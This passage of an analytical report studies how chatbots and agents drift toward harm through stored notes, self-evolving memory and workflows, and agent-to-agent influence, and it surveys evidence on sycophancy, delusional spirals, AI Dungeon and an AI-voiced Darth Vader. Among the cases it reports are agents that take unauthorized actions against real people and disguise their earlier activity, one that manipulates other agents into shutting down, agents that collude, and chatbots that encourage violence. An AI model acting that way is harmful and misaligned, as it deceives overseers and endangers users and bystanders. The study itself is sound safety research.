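Some models do not show this effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in safety-trained models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, which may have written poor profiles. Context about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1.

In an invented example of how notes could build on each other, a man talks to Bram over ten sessions, and Bram stores one note after each.

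| Session | What happens | Bram's new note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The man asks for a ghost story and enjoys it. | User likes dark stories. |
| 2 | He asks for "a story". Bram tells one about a shipwreck, and he calls it great. | Likes shipwrecks in which people die. |
| 3 | He asks for another. Bram describes a drowning at length. | Likes realistic detail. |
| 4 | He calls the next story "a bit much" but asks how it ends. | Wants to hear dark stories to the end. |
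| 5 | He mentions that his brother Tom works on a ferry. | Brother Tom works on a ferry. |
| 6 | Bram names a drowned deckhand Tom. The man writes "ha, poor Tom". | Enjoys stories about people he knows. |
| 7 | He asks for a soup recipe. Bram adds a tale about a poisoned crew, and he does not object. | Dark humour is welcome in any conversation. |
| 8 | He cannot sleep. Bram tells him about sailors who fell overboard at night. | Tell dark stories when he cannot sleep. |
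| 9 | He worries about Tom's job. Bram recounts ferry disasters, and he asks questions. | Interested in ferry accidents. |
| 10 | A storm has delayed Tom's ferry, and the man is frightened. Bram begins a story in which Tom does not come home. | |

Bram's weights were the same in all ten sessions. The first note was accurate, and most of the later ones were only slightly wrong. The note from session 4 left out the complaint, and the one from session 7 applied a taste in stories to every kind of conversation. By session 10 the notes described a frightened man as someone who wanted to hear about drowning. Without the notes, Bram would probably have comforted him.

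Memory can correct an agent as easily as mislead it, if the right information is recorded. Every note in this example errs in the same direction, but real notes need not. If Bram had written "found the last story too much" after session 4, the later sessions could have become gentler.

### Agents that learn from their own record

Companion chatbots mostly store facts about users. Other agents store records of their own work, such as which approach succeeded and what feedback it received, and use them to do better next time. Researchers call an agent that improves itself this way self-evolving. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) identify four parts of such an agent that could change: the model's weights, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order in which the agent carries out its steps). They found that safety declined when models changed their own weights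 by training themselves. The other three parts can change without any training.

| What the agent could change | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, over three rounds of software repair | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of coding problems | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
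| | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The agent in the memory experiment used Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights. It summarised its strategies for fixing software, and the researchers put the summaries in its context before they sent the harmful requests. In the workflow experiment, a program rearranged the steps of a different agent, which used Qwen2.5-72B, to improve its score on coding problems. The winning arrangement, which looked harmless, had the agent write three independent answers and then combine them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

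Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse with 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, the agent could write a tool, for example to unpack a compressed folder. In the second, it could reuse the tool where security mattered, such as on a folder rigged to overwrite system files. Another language model judged that the eight models tested behaved unsafely in 65.5% of these cases on average. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so the result measures the risk of reusing tools rather than a decline in safety.

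An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from good feedback. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which reruns the memory and tool tests, explains how the agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and retrieves them as guides for similar requests. A customer service agent whose refunds earned high ratings may therefore start offering refunds to people who have not asked for them. This resembles the learning from ratings that Williams and colleagues studied, except that the agent stores what it learned in its notes.

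To test this, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of memories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the action that had earned praise before, although it now harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the memories, none of the models did anything unsafe. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the test measures how models respond to misleading memories, not how often such memories form.

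A smaller experiment let the memories form during 100 simulated rounds of customer service. The agent behaved steadily until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. That one refund seems to have been enough to start the drop in safety, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because each test used only ten requests.

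*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that solved mathematics problems and carried over only a list of its past decisions and rewards. Using a coding tool deducted 0.7 points, and reasoning without help deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Since the tool deducted 0.5 points more, it increased the expected reward on an easy problem only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/1.2, or about 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, the threshold was 0.5/5, or 10 percentage points.

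The researchers gave the agent a growing number of easy problems and then tested it on hard ones. They compared GPT-4.1-mini and three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model. Two of the Qwen versions had extra training, by the methods DPO and GRPO, to encourage them to use the tool when appropriate.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before → after five rounds | Correct answers on hard problems, before → after |
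|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The two versions with extra training started out ahead of the ordinary Qwen model and finished behind it. Five rounds of experience had outweighed that training. Han and colleagues call the new behaviour self-interested, but their results fit this description poorly. On hard problems, using the calculator probably gained more points than it lost, so an agent carefully pursuing points would have kept using it. The agent seems to have carried a habit from easy problems to hard ones, as people also do. Skipping a calculator is ethically minor, but the same process could weaken a safety check that seems unnecessary in a hundred routine cases.

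Other researchers found similar effects. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that did household tasks in a simulated home or worked on websites. The agents' memories came entirely from harmless tasks, yet in the household setting harmful requests soon began to succeed more often. The rate stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), researchers built a memory to resemble one shaped by earlier mistakes. Unsafe answers dropped substantially when the researchers removed it, which suggests that the memory was the cause.

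How drift would develop over years is much less clear. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that if an agent loses 1% of its safety in each generation, it would lose about 40% after 50 generations, because 0.99^50 is about 0.605. The constant 1% rate is an assumption. The household agents lost most of their safety early, and the customer service agent lost it abruptly, so a developer who expects a slow, steady decline may look for the wrong pattern.

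### Agents that change one another

When several agents share a conversation, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. Han and colleagues studied this with eight agents that repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. If *q* is the chance that enough others will join, a colluder's capital is multiplied on average by 1.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) = 0.8 + 0.4*q*. Colluding therefore pays on average when *q* is more than one half, so what an agent sees the others do can change its choice.

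The researchers had trained some of the agents not to collude. When success required only two or four colluders, early successes encouraged other agents to join, and collusion rose over three rounds despite the training. In one run that required four, the number of colluders went from five to seven to all eight. When success required six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents, and collusion often fell almost to zero. The same models with the same training ended up behaving in opposite ways, depending on whether collusion had worked in the first round.

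Shapira and colleagues studied six OpenClaw agents that had persistent memory, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, tried to make them fail, and often succeeded.

In one case a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages and to end each answer with a question. They were still doing so nine days later. By then, although the researcher had asked only for a conversation, they had designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a reusable skill, and Flux had set up a background program to check for new messages indefinitely.

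Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with their own rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

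None of this required a change to Ash's model or even a new entry in its memory, because the text behind an old link had changed. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the danger arises when a piece of experience becomes a strategy or procedure and gains authority. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites research on a related case, in which an agent acts without permission because its memory falsely records that it has permission.

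Agents can also make one another more careful. When a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The two later posted summaries of their day, and Doug warned Mira that the request looked like part of a manipulation attempt. They agreed on a more cautious policy, though nobody had told them to discuss the subject. Doug had earlier taught Mira, at a researcher's request, how to download research papers on a machine with a different set-up.

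Shapira and colleagues showed that such changes can occur in a working system, but they did not estimate how often. Their participants were looking for weaknesses, people started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely pursued plans on their own even when told to.

### Do ordinary users start afresh too often for drift to matter?

A sceptic could say that all these experiments exaggerate drift, because ordinary users ask a question, get an answer and leave. Researchers instead hold unusually long conversations, write misleading memories by hand or give an agent only easy problems.

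For someone who wants a recipe or a bug fix, drift within a conversation is probably a minor problem. Microsoft said that the vast majority of Bing users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, Search Engine Land reported. Lu and colleagues' results also support this view, because a model that follows the latest message will usually recover when the subject changes.

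But Bing was a search engine, and people use companion chatbots differently. Even at Bing's rate, a companion app with a million conversations a day would have 10,000 long ones, probably concentrated among its most attached users. Drift can also happen in fewer than 50 messages. Microsoft noticed problems in conversations of about 15 or more questions, and the simulated conversations in which models drifted had at most 15 turns. The simulated conversations were also about emotional problems, which are a common reason for long conversations with a companion.

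The objection is much weaker against persistent memory. The man in the example opened a new conversation with Bram every time, but this did not help because his notes came back too. Users may not know which notes exist. An agent's saved tools and instructions can also survive a restart. Even deleting something from memory may not remove it from a conversation already in progress. When a researcher demanded that Ash delete their name, Ash removed it from its files, but the name was still in the current context.

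An agent can also lose its caution when a new conversation starts. After Ash had refused one researcher's suspicious requests, the researcher took the display name of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in the same channel because it could see that the account hadn't changed. In a new private channel, without the earlier conversation in its context, Ash accepted the false identity and, when told to, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions.

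## What have users met, and how often?

Outside experiments, the evidence about what users encounter varies widely in quality. A complete chat log shows what a chatbot wrote, while an app store review shows only what someone says it wrote. Neither shows how common the behaviour is, and to measure that, researchers need a large sample of conversations that weren't selected for bad behaviour.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

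The most detailed record comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Stanford researchers. It draws on the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had, by their own or their families' account, harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o (81%). Journalists had already investigated some of the cases, and their reporting matched the logs.

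After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. The chatbot flattered them for deciding to notify space agencies. Another user first asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. When a third shared articles that cast doubt on AI sentience, the chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that what they had discovered put them in danger. One user, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

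Some users also built a persistent memory by hand. One asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into conversation after conversation and kept revising it.

To count such behaviour, the researchers wrote 28 labels, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a language model apply them to every message. They then checked 560 messages themselves. The language model agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time, and nearly all its errors were false alarms. Some labels were much more reliable than others. The chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of its messages, and human readers confirmed 13 of the 14 examples of this label that they checked. It attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages, but here the readers confirmed only 4 of 13. Sycophancy of one kind or another appeared in more than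 70% of the chatbots' messages. (The paper's introduction says 80%.)

Two of the researchers read every message that the language model had labelled as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others, then looked at the chatbot's replies. A reply could fall into more than one category in this table.

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
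|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

In one of the violent cases, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

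The paper also gives a second figure for encouraging violence, 17%. This is probably a mistake, since Moore and colleagues' project website gives 33.3% for encouraging violence and 16.7% for discouraging it. But the higher figure is also uncertain. It represents about 28 of the 82 messages and depends on a label that human readers confirmed in only 3 of 10 checks. If the same error rate applied to those 28, about 8 would remain, or 10% of the 82. The label may well be more accurate right after a user has talked about violence, so the true figure could be anywhere between 10% and 33%, and ten checks are too few to settle it. Human readers confirmed the labels for encouraging self-harm and for discouraging violence just as rarely.

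Only two of the 19 users sent five or more of the violent messages, and only three sent five or more of the suicidal ones. The percentages therefore describe a few people's worst conversations. Futurism reported that Moore called these conversations "edge cases" even within this group.

Romantic messages were much more common. At least 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. When they did, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Lu and colleagues could not measure this kind of mutual reinforcement with simulated users. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point. Romance may keep people talking, or people settling in for a long conversation may be more inclined to romance,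 and the logs fit both explanations.

### Why these rates do not describe ordinary use

The researchers recruited people because something had gone wrong, and they left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. All 19 logs therefore contain delusions, however rare delusions are among chatbot users in general. The rates for the chatbots' behaviour have a similar problem, because there is no comparison group. Suppose a study of harmed users found that a chatbot flattered them in 70% of its messages. If the chatbot flatters everyone that often, flattery might have little to do with the harm. If it flatters most people in only 10% of its messages, flattery might have a lot to do with it.

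Moore and colleagues say that their sample is not representative, that the experiences they studied may be rare, and that several of their labels describe behaviour that also occurs in harmless conversations. For example, one of their six signs of sycophancy is a chatbot restating a user's question before answering it.

More cases of the same kind would not show how common these experiences are. Futurism reported that the Human Line Project, the support group that supplied many of the logs, had received 350 cases. The 19 are therefore not the only cases, but the 350 come from people who knew of the group and chose to contact it, and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about such episodes. These accounts help explain what the experience is like, but they are not an independent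 check on the logs, because many of the interviewees had also given their conversations to Moore and colleagues.

### A sample of 1.5 million conversations

Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires a sample of all users' conversations, which usually only the developer has. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so this is largely a company's study of its own product.

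The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, to adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or to act against their own values. A smaller Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". For false beliefs, "severe" meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or given the user fabricated information.

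Severe cases of this kind occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some, Claude agreed over dozens of messages that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In others, it told users that they were prophets or gods. Claude more often agreed with what the user already believed than made things up itself. The other two kinds of severe case were rarer, though each occurred in at least one conversation in 10,000. In some of these, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, received complete messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and seem to have sent them unchanged.

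A rate of 0.076% sounds negligible, but the number of conversations is very large. Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

The number of people affected depends on how many such conversations each of them has in a day. If each has one, 76,000 people are affected. If they average two, perhaps because people who believe in a conspiracy keep coming back to discuss it, the number is 38,000. The assumed 100 million is not Claude's actual traffic, and another company's chatbot could have a different rate.

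The 0.076% also measures only what could happen to the user. To find cases where it did happen, the researchers looked for users who acted on a false belief or expressed regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some of those users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later felt that the words were not theirs. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

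The rate could also be too high. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% is about 1,140. If the rating model wrongly gave the top rating to one ordinary conversation in 3,000, about 500 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that check is too coarse to rule out so small an error rate.

The rate varied widely by subject. Counting moderate and severe cases together, Sharma and colleagues found a rate of about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations. Moore and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, advice or companionship. Claude's overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the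 rate for a companion chatbot, whose users talk mostly about themselves.

The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. This might reflect new models, a change in who gave ratings, or growing trust in AI, but the researchers do not claim to know which.

### What a flattering reply does to people

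Delusions are an extreme outcome. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined whether sycophancy also affects people who are not in crisis.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than human respondents did. One set of questions used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on who was in the wrong. In all of these posts the vote had gone against the writer, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The forum's vote can be mistaken, but a person who asks only a chatbot would often not learn that most others disagree.

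Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effects of sycophancy. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the chatbot, one set to be about as sycophantic as commercial products and the other less so.

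| Experiment | How far people felt in the right | Willingness to apologize or put things right |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live conversation, people who received sycophantic replies rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends, than people who received non-sycophantic replies. Neither a friendly tone nor the supposed source of the reply significantly changed these effects, so telling users that they are talking to an AI would probably not protect them. In an earlier preprint of the work, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also reported that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other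 person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain the effects.

Random assignment makes this the best evidence that a chatbot's flattery causes people to think differently. The effect is modest, though, and the researchers measured intentions immediately after a single session, so they do not know how many participants later apologized. They also compared flattering replies with critical ones, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves.

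The participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real ratings, where users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe problems. Both results make it more plausible that some users would reward harmful replies, as Williams and colleagues had to assume.

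### People who never chose to use the agent

An agent with tools can also reach people who have never opened the app. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this had happened in its own tests, in which agents running on several models attempted a cyber security challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

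In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created false online identities and used them to pressure the person who reviewed code changes. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that, when challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the code.

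The maintainer was a target of the agent's behaviour but not its user, and had no developer's warning to read or settings to change. AISI knows of no real harm from any of the 19 actions. In a passage of its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI writes that it is unsure how far the model recognized that the people were real.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but like the Stanford figures, this does not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, such as booking a train. AISI was testing the limits of what the models could do, so it had given the agents a hacking task, unrestricted internet access and none of the usual cyber safeguards. Still, although AISI had good reason to expect hacking in this test, it did not expect the agents to direct it at strangers.

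### Companion chatbots and users' complaints

The evidence about companion chatbots covers more people but gives less detail about what happened to each of them. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang and Meng, 2024) examines 35,390 excerpts from conversations between 10,149 users and Replika, a popular companion chatbot. It sorts the harmful behaviour into six categories: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and disinformation, and privacy violations. It also distinguishes four roles the chatbot played in the harm: perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler. The role matters to the developer because a chatbot that insults a user unprompted presents a different problem from one that helps a user insult somebody else.

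An excerpt shows what the chatbot wrote but may omit the earlier messages, so someone who sees only a cruel reply cannot tell whether the user had repeatedly asked for one. Testers can use the categories as a list of behaviours to look for, but the number of excerpts in each category would not show how often a typical user meets that behaviour.

Reviews are weaker evidence, because they contain only the user's account. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour et al., 2025) analysed about 800 reviews that complained of sexual harassment or similar behaviour by Replika. Users described uninvited sexual remarks, and some complaints concerned sexual role-play with minors. In 317 of the reviews (39.6%), the complaint was too vague to establish the kind of incident. Because the study sampled only complaints, it does not show what share of Replika's users met harassment.

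Some reviewers thought the chatbot had picked up abusive language from other users and was repeating it. SimSimi did work this way, and the same could be true of Replika, but reviewers cannot see how a company trains its model. A chatbot could also produce such remarks because of its original training data, or because the developer designed it to flirt. The complaints are numerous and similar enough to justify an investigation, but they are much better evidence that people felt harassed than of why the chatbot behaved as it did.

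Two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 over claims of dependency, delusions and suicide. The claims were unproven when filed.

### What remains unmeasured

The scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* distinguishes risks that researchers have observed from risks that they infer from companies' incentives, which it treats as hypotheses to test. The observed risks include unsafe replies in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance among some heavy users. Several of the most important quantities are still inferred rather than observed.

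Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so their rate does not give the risk per person, who may have thousands of conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot five times a day has 1,825 conversations a year. At a rate of 0.076%, each such user would have about 1.4 severe cases a year (1,825 × 0.00076). The cases almost certainly cluster, with most people having none and a few having many. To find out how few, researchers would have to follow individual users over time, which the Anthropic study did not do, partly to protect privacy.

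It is also unclear how often chatbots cause delusions. A person who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot more, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse, or the illness may only become visible in the conversations. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses of their participants and no record of their earlier mental health. OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis, but these do not measure whether the chatbot helped or harmed them.

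These studies also do not establish how much of the behaviour came from learning. GPT-4o might have flattered a user as much in the first message as in the thousandth, or it might have changed as the conversation and its stored notes grew. The exported ChatGPT logs can contain hidden messages that influence the visible replies, and Moore and colleagues left these out of their analysis. To determine whether a chatbot changed or behaved this way from the start, a researcher would need everything in its context window when it wrote each reply, and would need to test the same model again without that context.

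## What makes an encounter ethically questionable?

Disturbing content is not wrong in itself. People pay to see horror films and tragedies, and ghost stories are meant to frighten. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) describes *Nevermind*, a 2016 horror game that estimates players' stress as they explore dreamlike surroundings. The game is designed to add dangers when a player's stress rises and ease off when the player calms down.

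Bram treated the frightened man whose brother worked on a ferry in a similar way. But the player of *Nevermind* chose a game that does this, and its designers decided how far it would go. Melhart and colleagues call such content intentionally transgressive and point out that designers can tune it even when an autonomous system controls it. They consider unintended harmful content a much more complex problem.

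Content can be intended and still be unacceptable, though. Melhart and colleagues also warn that game companies can use models of players' behaviour and emotions to find people prone to overspending and to time offers to their mood. A company that did this would be acting deliberately, and most people would think its conduct worse than a character swearing by accident. Two games that went wrong, AI Dungeon and Fortnite, show what matters besides intention.

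### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure that Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched in December 2019. The player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. At first, the game used a model from OpenAI. In Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, co-founder Nick Walton describes a player who hands a dragon a pastry and ends up opening a bakery with the dragon. The game had 100,000 players within a week and more than a million after six weeks.

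The model also wrote sexual scenes that players had not asked for. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that a player could get such a scene by trying to mount a dragon to travel. Within days of the launch, Walton acknowledged that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable". In the first months, players also noticed and said publicly that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added a "safe mode" that filtered out certain words. Without it, the Utah Business reporter's first adventure, about a princess rescuing her kingdom, soon became extremely graphic.

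"It's not something we expected," Walton told the reporter. He explained that the makers of a traditional game start with nothing and program everything that can happen, whereas the makers of a language model start with everything possible and have to add limits. Although the behaviour may have been unanticipated at launch, it no longer was when they spoke in February 2021, because Latitude had known about the problem for more than a year.

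Some players prompted this material deliberately. In April 2021 OpenAI found that players were using the game to produce sexual stories about children and asked Latitude to act immediately. According to Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which blocked even the fantasy violence common in adventure games, or quickly build its own. It built its own and began testing on 26 April without telling players. Some saw only an error message saying that the AI didn't know what to say.

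The filter made many mistakes. It flagged a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose character, a mother, could not hug her children goodbye before work. The first version also banned players automatically, some of them wrongly. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they could also read the player's other stories.

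Many of these stories were intimate. One player discovered a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, analysed 188,000 of them, and found sexually explicit words in 31%. Another player had used the game to deal with childhood sexual abuse, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene at any time. That player told Vice that the new moderation was like discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

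Latitude later admitted that many players had not been at fault. Community members had found unsafe material in the data Latitude used to adapt OpenAI's model to the game. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then discovered that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data. The game therefore kept adding forbidden scenes to people's stories, and Latitude banned some players for text they had not written. Melhart and colleagues conclude that all the blame fell on users, although the model had written the stories with them.

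Latitude ended the manual review of private stories in August 2021 and has since apologized. It declined to tell Wired how many adventures contained sexual content, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model introduced it. Latitude's later policy, described in *How does content moderation work?*, limits what the model can write and does not penalize players for anything in private, single-player stories. The model generates several replies at each turn, so the player can receive another if one fails the filter.

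### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader, the Star Wars villain, to its online game Fortnite as a character players could talk to. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and a second model converted them to speech in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) described Vader as an "experimental feature" and quoted Jones's family, who wanted fans of all ages to enjoy the character.

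According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the update went live at 7 am Eastern time. By 8:30 people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while demanding to know what he ate. Vader repeated the swear word as he told her that vulgarity did not become her. About 40 minutes later, another clip showed him using a homophobic slur, apparently after a player asked about British slang for cigarettes. Epic announced at 11:19 that it had fixed the swearing, and it also changed how Vader responded to the cigarette question. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that other clips showed him making offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people.

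Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that Epic had written instructions and filters to prevent harmful replies, and that children could talk to Vader only if a parent agreed. Vader would also leave a player's squad if the player repeatedly tried to make him break the rules. But the slur he used is also an ordinary British word for a cigarette. It accurately answered the player's question, but anyone who saw only the clip heard a famous voice using a homophobic insult.

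### Five considerations, three hard cases

Five considerations help explain what is wrong with such encounters: consent, deception, vulnerability, being made a participant, and lasting harm. Three invented users of Bram show how each applies.

Karim, an adult, asks for a frightening story about a ship trapped in ice, and Bram describes in detail how the crew tortures a cabin boy. Ines insults Bram for an hour to see what will happen, and Bram finally answers with racist abuse. Leo, who is nine, borrows his mother's tablet and asks for a pirate story. Bram tells him about a hanging, then says, "I'll be lonely when you go to bed."

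Karim consented to a frightening story. He could hardly have approved every scene in advance, since surprise is part of horror, but most people who ask for a horror story about a ship in the ice do not expect the torture of a child. Bram could have asked him how dark the story should be. Ines invited abuse, so she has less to complain about than someone who did not, but wanting to see a chatbot lose its temper is different from agreeing to racism. In Fortnite, her squad might also have heard the abuse, and they had not invited it. Leo is too young to consent for himself, and his mother agreed only to an app that tells stories.

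Miller and colleagues think that deception is unacceptable by default and that developers should have to justify each exception. They found an implicit deception in Tay. Readers had to look for the statement that the account was a bot, but a picture of a young woman appeared beside every post. A story does not deceive someone who knows it is a story, so Bram has deceived neither Karim nor Ines. Leo, however, may well believe that Bram will be lonely. Chat logs of people with delusions suggest that some adults would believe it too, so a sentence that is harmless fiction to one user can be a harmful falsehood to another.

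A person is vulnerable if they are less able than most to resist what the system does or to recover from it. Leo's age makes him vulnerable, and a developer could at least try to find out how old he is. Screen Rant notes that app stores rate AI Dungeon 17+, but a rating does not stop a child from using a parent's tablet. Karim may be vulnerable in a way nobody can see, for example if he was abused as a boy. That would not be a reason to refuse him dark fiction, since the abuse survivor who played AI Dungeon found it therapeutic. Having control over the scene helped that player, and an unrequested scene takes that control away. Even Ines may have needed the outlet. One man told Vice that he valued being able to be rude and threatening to a Replika chatbot without feeling guilty afterwards.

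Participation matters because people care about what they do as well as what they see. Karim only listened. If Bram had asked him to choose the next torture, he might have been ashamed of answering. AI Dungeon involves players more closely than a story does, because the model continues an adventure they began and may describe what their own character does. Ines took part willingly, which weakens her complaint but does not make the abuse acceptable if other people could hear it. Bram involved Leo more subtly, by making an ordinary bedtime seem like an unkind act towards a friend.

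Harm is more serious if it lasts. Karim may be disgusted for a minute and forget the story by morning. The abuse of Ines could continue if Bram stores a note that she enjoys insults and greets her with one next week. Leo might have nightmares or start hiding the tablet under his pillow. In AI Dungeon, some of the most lasting harm may have come from the remedy, since a player could forget an unpleasant scene more easily than a ban or the knowledge that a stranger had read their fantasies. A pleasant conversation can also do lasting harm if it talks someone out of apologizing to a friend.

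Leo's encounter is probably the worst of the three, although its text is the mildest. The encounter fails on consent and deception, Leo is the most vulnerable, and Bram made him responsible for its feelings. A reviewer who read Bram's three replies without knowing who had received them would probably rank Leo's as the least questionable.

### If the system introduces the wrong

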